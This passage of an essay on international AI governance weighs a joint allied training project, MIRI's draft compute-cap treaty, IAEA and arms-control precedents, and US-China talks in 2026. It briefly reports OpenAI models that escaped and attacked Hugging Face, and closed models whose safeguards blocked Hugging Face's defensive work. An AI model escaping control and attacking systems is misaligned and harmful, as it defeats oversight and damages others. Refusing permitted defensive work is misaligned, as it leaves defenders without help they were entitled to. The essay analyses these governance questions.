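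Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies to train frontier models together. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution determined how much technology it received and how early it got its aircraft. He estimates that a training run of 10^29 FLOP, possible by 2030, would need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. The power figure assumes chips much more efficient than the H100, since 20 million H100s would draw about 28 gigawatts.

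Allies could share the cost, and they have some leverage because an American project couldn't easily do without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield ranks the joint project above corporate and purely national ones for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility, and he admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. He also ranks it as the least adversarial of the three. That last ranking is doubtful, because Chinese leaders could find a project that combined every advanced American ally and excluded China more threatening than several competing companies.

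### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop frontier development until researchers know how to make it safe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another as large as Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model, which took 38 times the permitted compute to train.

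The draft would require owners to move clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 FLOP, so anyone with a smaller cluster could hardly break it. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because such research would otherwise make the limit meaningless. A country that broke the rules could face sanctions, cyberattacks and ultimately military strikes on its AI hardware.

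MIRI calls its numbers guesses. It expects negotiators to settle many details outside the treaty, as the IAEA did through separate inspection agreements with each country. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

A halt would make cheating more tempting, because a country that secretly carried on would have no competitors. The United States and China also seem unlikely to bomb each other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons. MIRI replies that nobody wins by building a superintelligence that kills everyone, so both governments have the same interest in stopping. The argument holds only if their leaders believe the danger is real and fairly close. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

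### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The IAEA has a regular budget of only about €400 million a year and spends more than a third of it on inspections and related checks. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to an AI agency. Shavit estimates that smaller training runs would require 232 inspectors, who would cost about $93 million a year at $400,000 each.

The IAEA's record is mixed and has depended largely on where its inspectors could go. At first they mainly visited sites that countries had declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex that inspectors visited regularly, and the IAEA uncovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice. But the agreement binds only countries that accept it, and Iran stopped applying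 it in 2021.

North Korea's case shows that inspectors can detect a violation without being able to stop it. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium figures, and in 1993 it refused them access to two suspicious sites. It expelled them in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

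Nuclear nonproliferation has also had successes. South Africa dismantled its bombs and let inspectors confirm it. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Much of this is due to alliances and diplomacy, which worked better because governments could get reasonably trustworthy information about one another.

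Belfield answers the objection that AI is just software by pointing out that training needs huge, visible facilities. This is a good answer, but it doesn't cover models that have already been trained.

| | Weapons-grade uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible | Needs an advanced factory | Takes hours |
| Ordinary uses | Very few | Very many | Very many |
| Amount needed to do harm | About 25 kilograms for a bomb | Falls as algorithms improve | One copy |

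IAEA inspectors can weigh a country's uranium and ask about any that is missing. AI inspectors could account for chips in a similar way, but not for model weights. They would also have to keep revising the number of chips considered dangerous.

An even larger difference is which countries the agency would inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons, and those countries accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect every country except the United States and China, where the most capable models are.

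Arms control between the superpowers is therefore a better precedent. The Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory held up agreements for years, so the treaties of the 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. But under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and their counterparts watched a plant in Utah. Hostile governments can evidently accept foreign inspectors when the task is narrow enough. However, examining a company's training records reveals more than checking the trucks that leave a factory. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies could well do the same.

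Nuclear inspections also took a long time to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its members agreed on standard inspection terms only in the early 1970s. An AI agency that opened in 2027 and moved at that pace would not have its inspection rules until after 2040.

### The bodies that exist in late 2026

Several international bodies now work on AI, but none can inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

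| Body | Members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess the evidence and publish reports |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies, academics and civil society | Discuss |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Compare methods and test models together |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, led by China | Promote cooperation and offer training |
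| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Exchange testing practices and warn of serious incidents |

The UN's AI panel first met on 3 March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such panels must balance usefulness to governments with independence from them, or lose their authority. The panel also relies on AI companies to volunteer much of its evidence, because it can't compel them to share it.

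The UN scientific panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel said that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement supports spending more on tests and safeguards, but it falls well short of the near-certainty of disaster that governments would probably need before signing MIRI's treaty.

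The report was ready for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva the following week. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes a two-day discussion of how to regulate AI when it changes faster than the rules. The dialogue can't adopt binding rules, but repeated meetings could help governments agree on common terms and tests.

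The network of national institutes is closer to practical work. It includes the American and British testing centres, but China is not a member. Joint tests could show, for instance, whether two institutes get the same result from the same model, which any inspection agency would need to know. The network's influence depends on the access each institute can negotiate with developers in its own country.

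China launched its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai on 16 July. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The body operates outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing (Caixin Global, 2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists general aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but does not mention inspections or penalties.

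### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the two sides hadn't said which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. Bessent had said the channel was for incidents that affect national security. The breach at Hugging Face might not have qualified, since both companies involved are based in the United States. Chinese companies would still have had good reason to want a warning, because the next escaped model could attack them.

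Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed not to let AI start major military operations without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work. Without an agreed definition, glancing at a computer's recommendation and pressing a button might count as human involvement.

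The leaders' public positions are further apart than these talks suggest. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). In September Trump had told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, though his Treasury secretary proposed a formal channel with China in the same week (Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026)).

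Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a broader plan, in which governments would begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify one another's promises, and finally create a global alert system. The first step should be easy because a treaty already bans biological weapons, however people make them. Verification is harder, and the September agreement skipped it and went straight to alerts. That may be sensible for now, since a warning is useful even from a government you don't trust.

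### Who would join, and on what terms

Most of these designs can limit the most capable models only if both the United States and China take part, and each sees AI as a way to get ahead of the other. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who helped write the proposal to certify countries, said this makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together, even though both want to avoid a catastrophe (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). An agreement can still begin without every important country. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it came into force. But both already had nuclear weapons when it began, so their absence did less damage than a country outside an AI agreement could do by training a more dangerous model than anyone else's.

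Countries with few chips worry about being shut out. Pakistan, a founding member of China's organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew similar complaints, and it promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. A chip agreement would need a comparable offer. China's new organisation comes with 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). That is a modest start, since the 28 other founders would average fewer than 180 places each even if they received all of them.

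Members of an agreement could offer poorer countries computing time in monitored data centres abroad. This would be cheaper than giving each country its own cluster, and inspectors could watch a few large sites more easily than many small ones. But the Fable order cut off foreign users within hours, so a government might reasonably prefer chips on its own territory, or at least open-weight models that nobody can switch off.

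Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models. The closed models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model. His experience is a good argument for giving defenders reliable access to capable models, but it doesn't settle whether everyone should have the weights, because attackers can download the same model.

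Before trying to set up an agency, the United States and China could agree on a list of incidents to report. Their testers could also examine the same open-weight model and compare results, which would reveal no secrets. Each country could then let the other's inspectors put sealed power meters on one ordinary data centre for a few months. If they couldn't agree on that, there would be little point in drafting a treaty that depended on inspecting their most advanced data centres.
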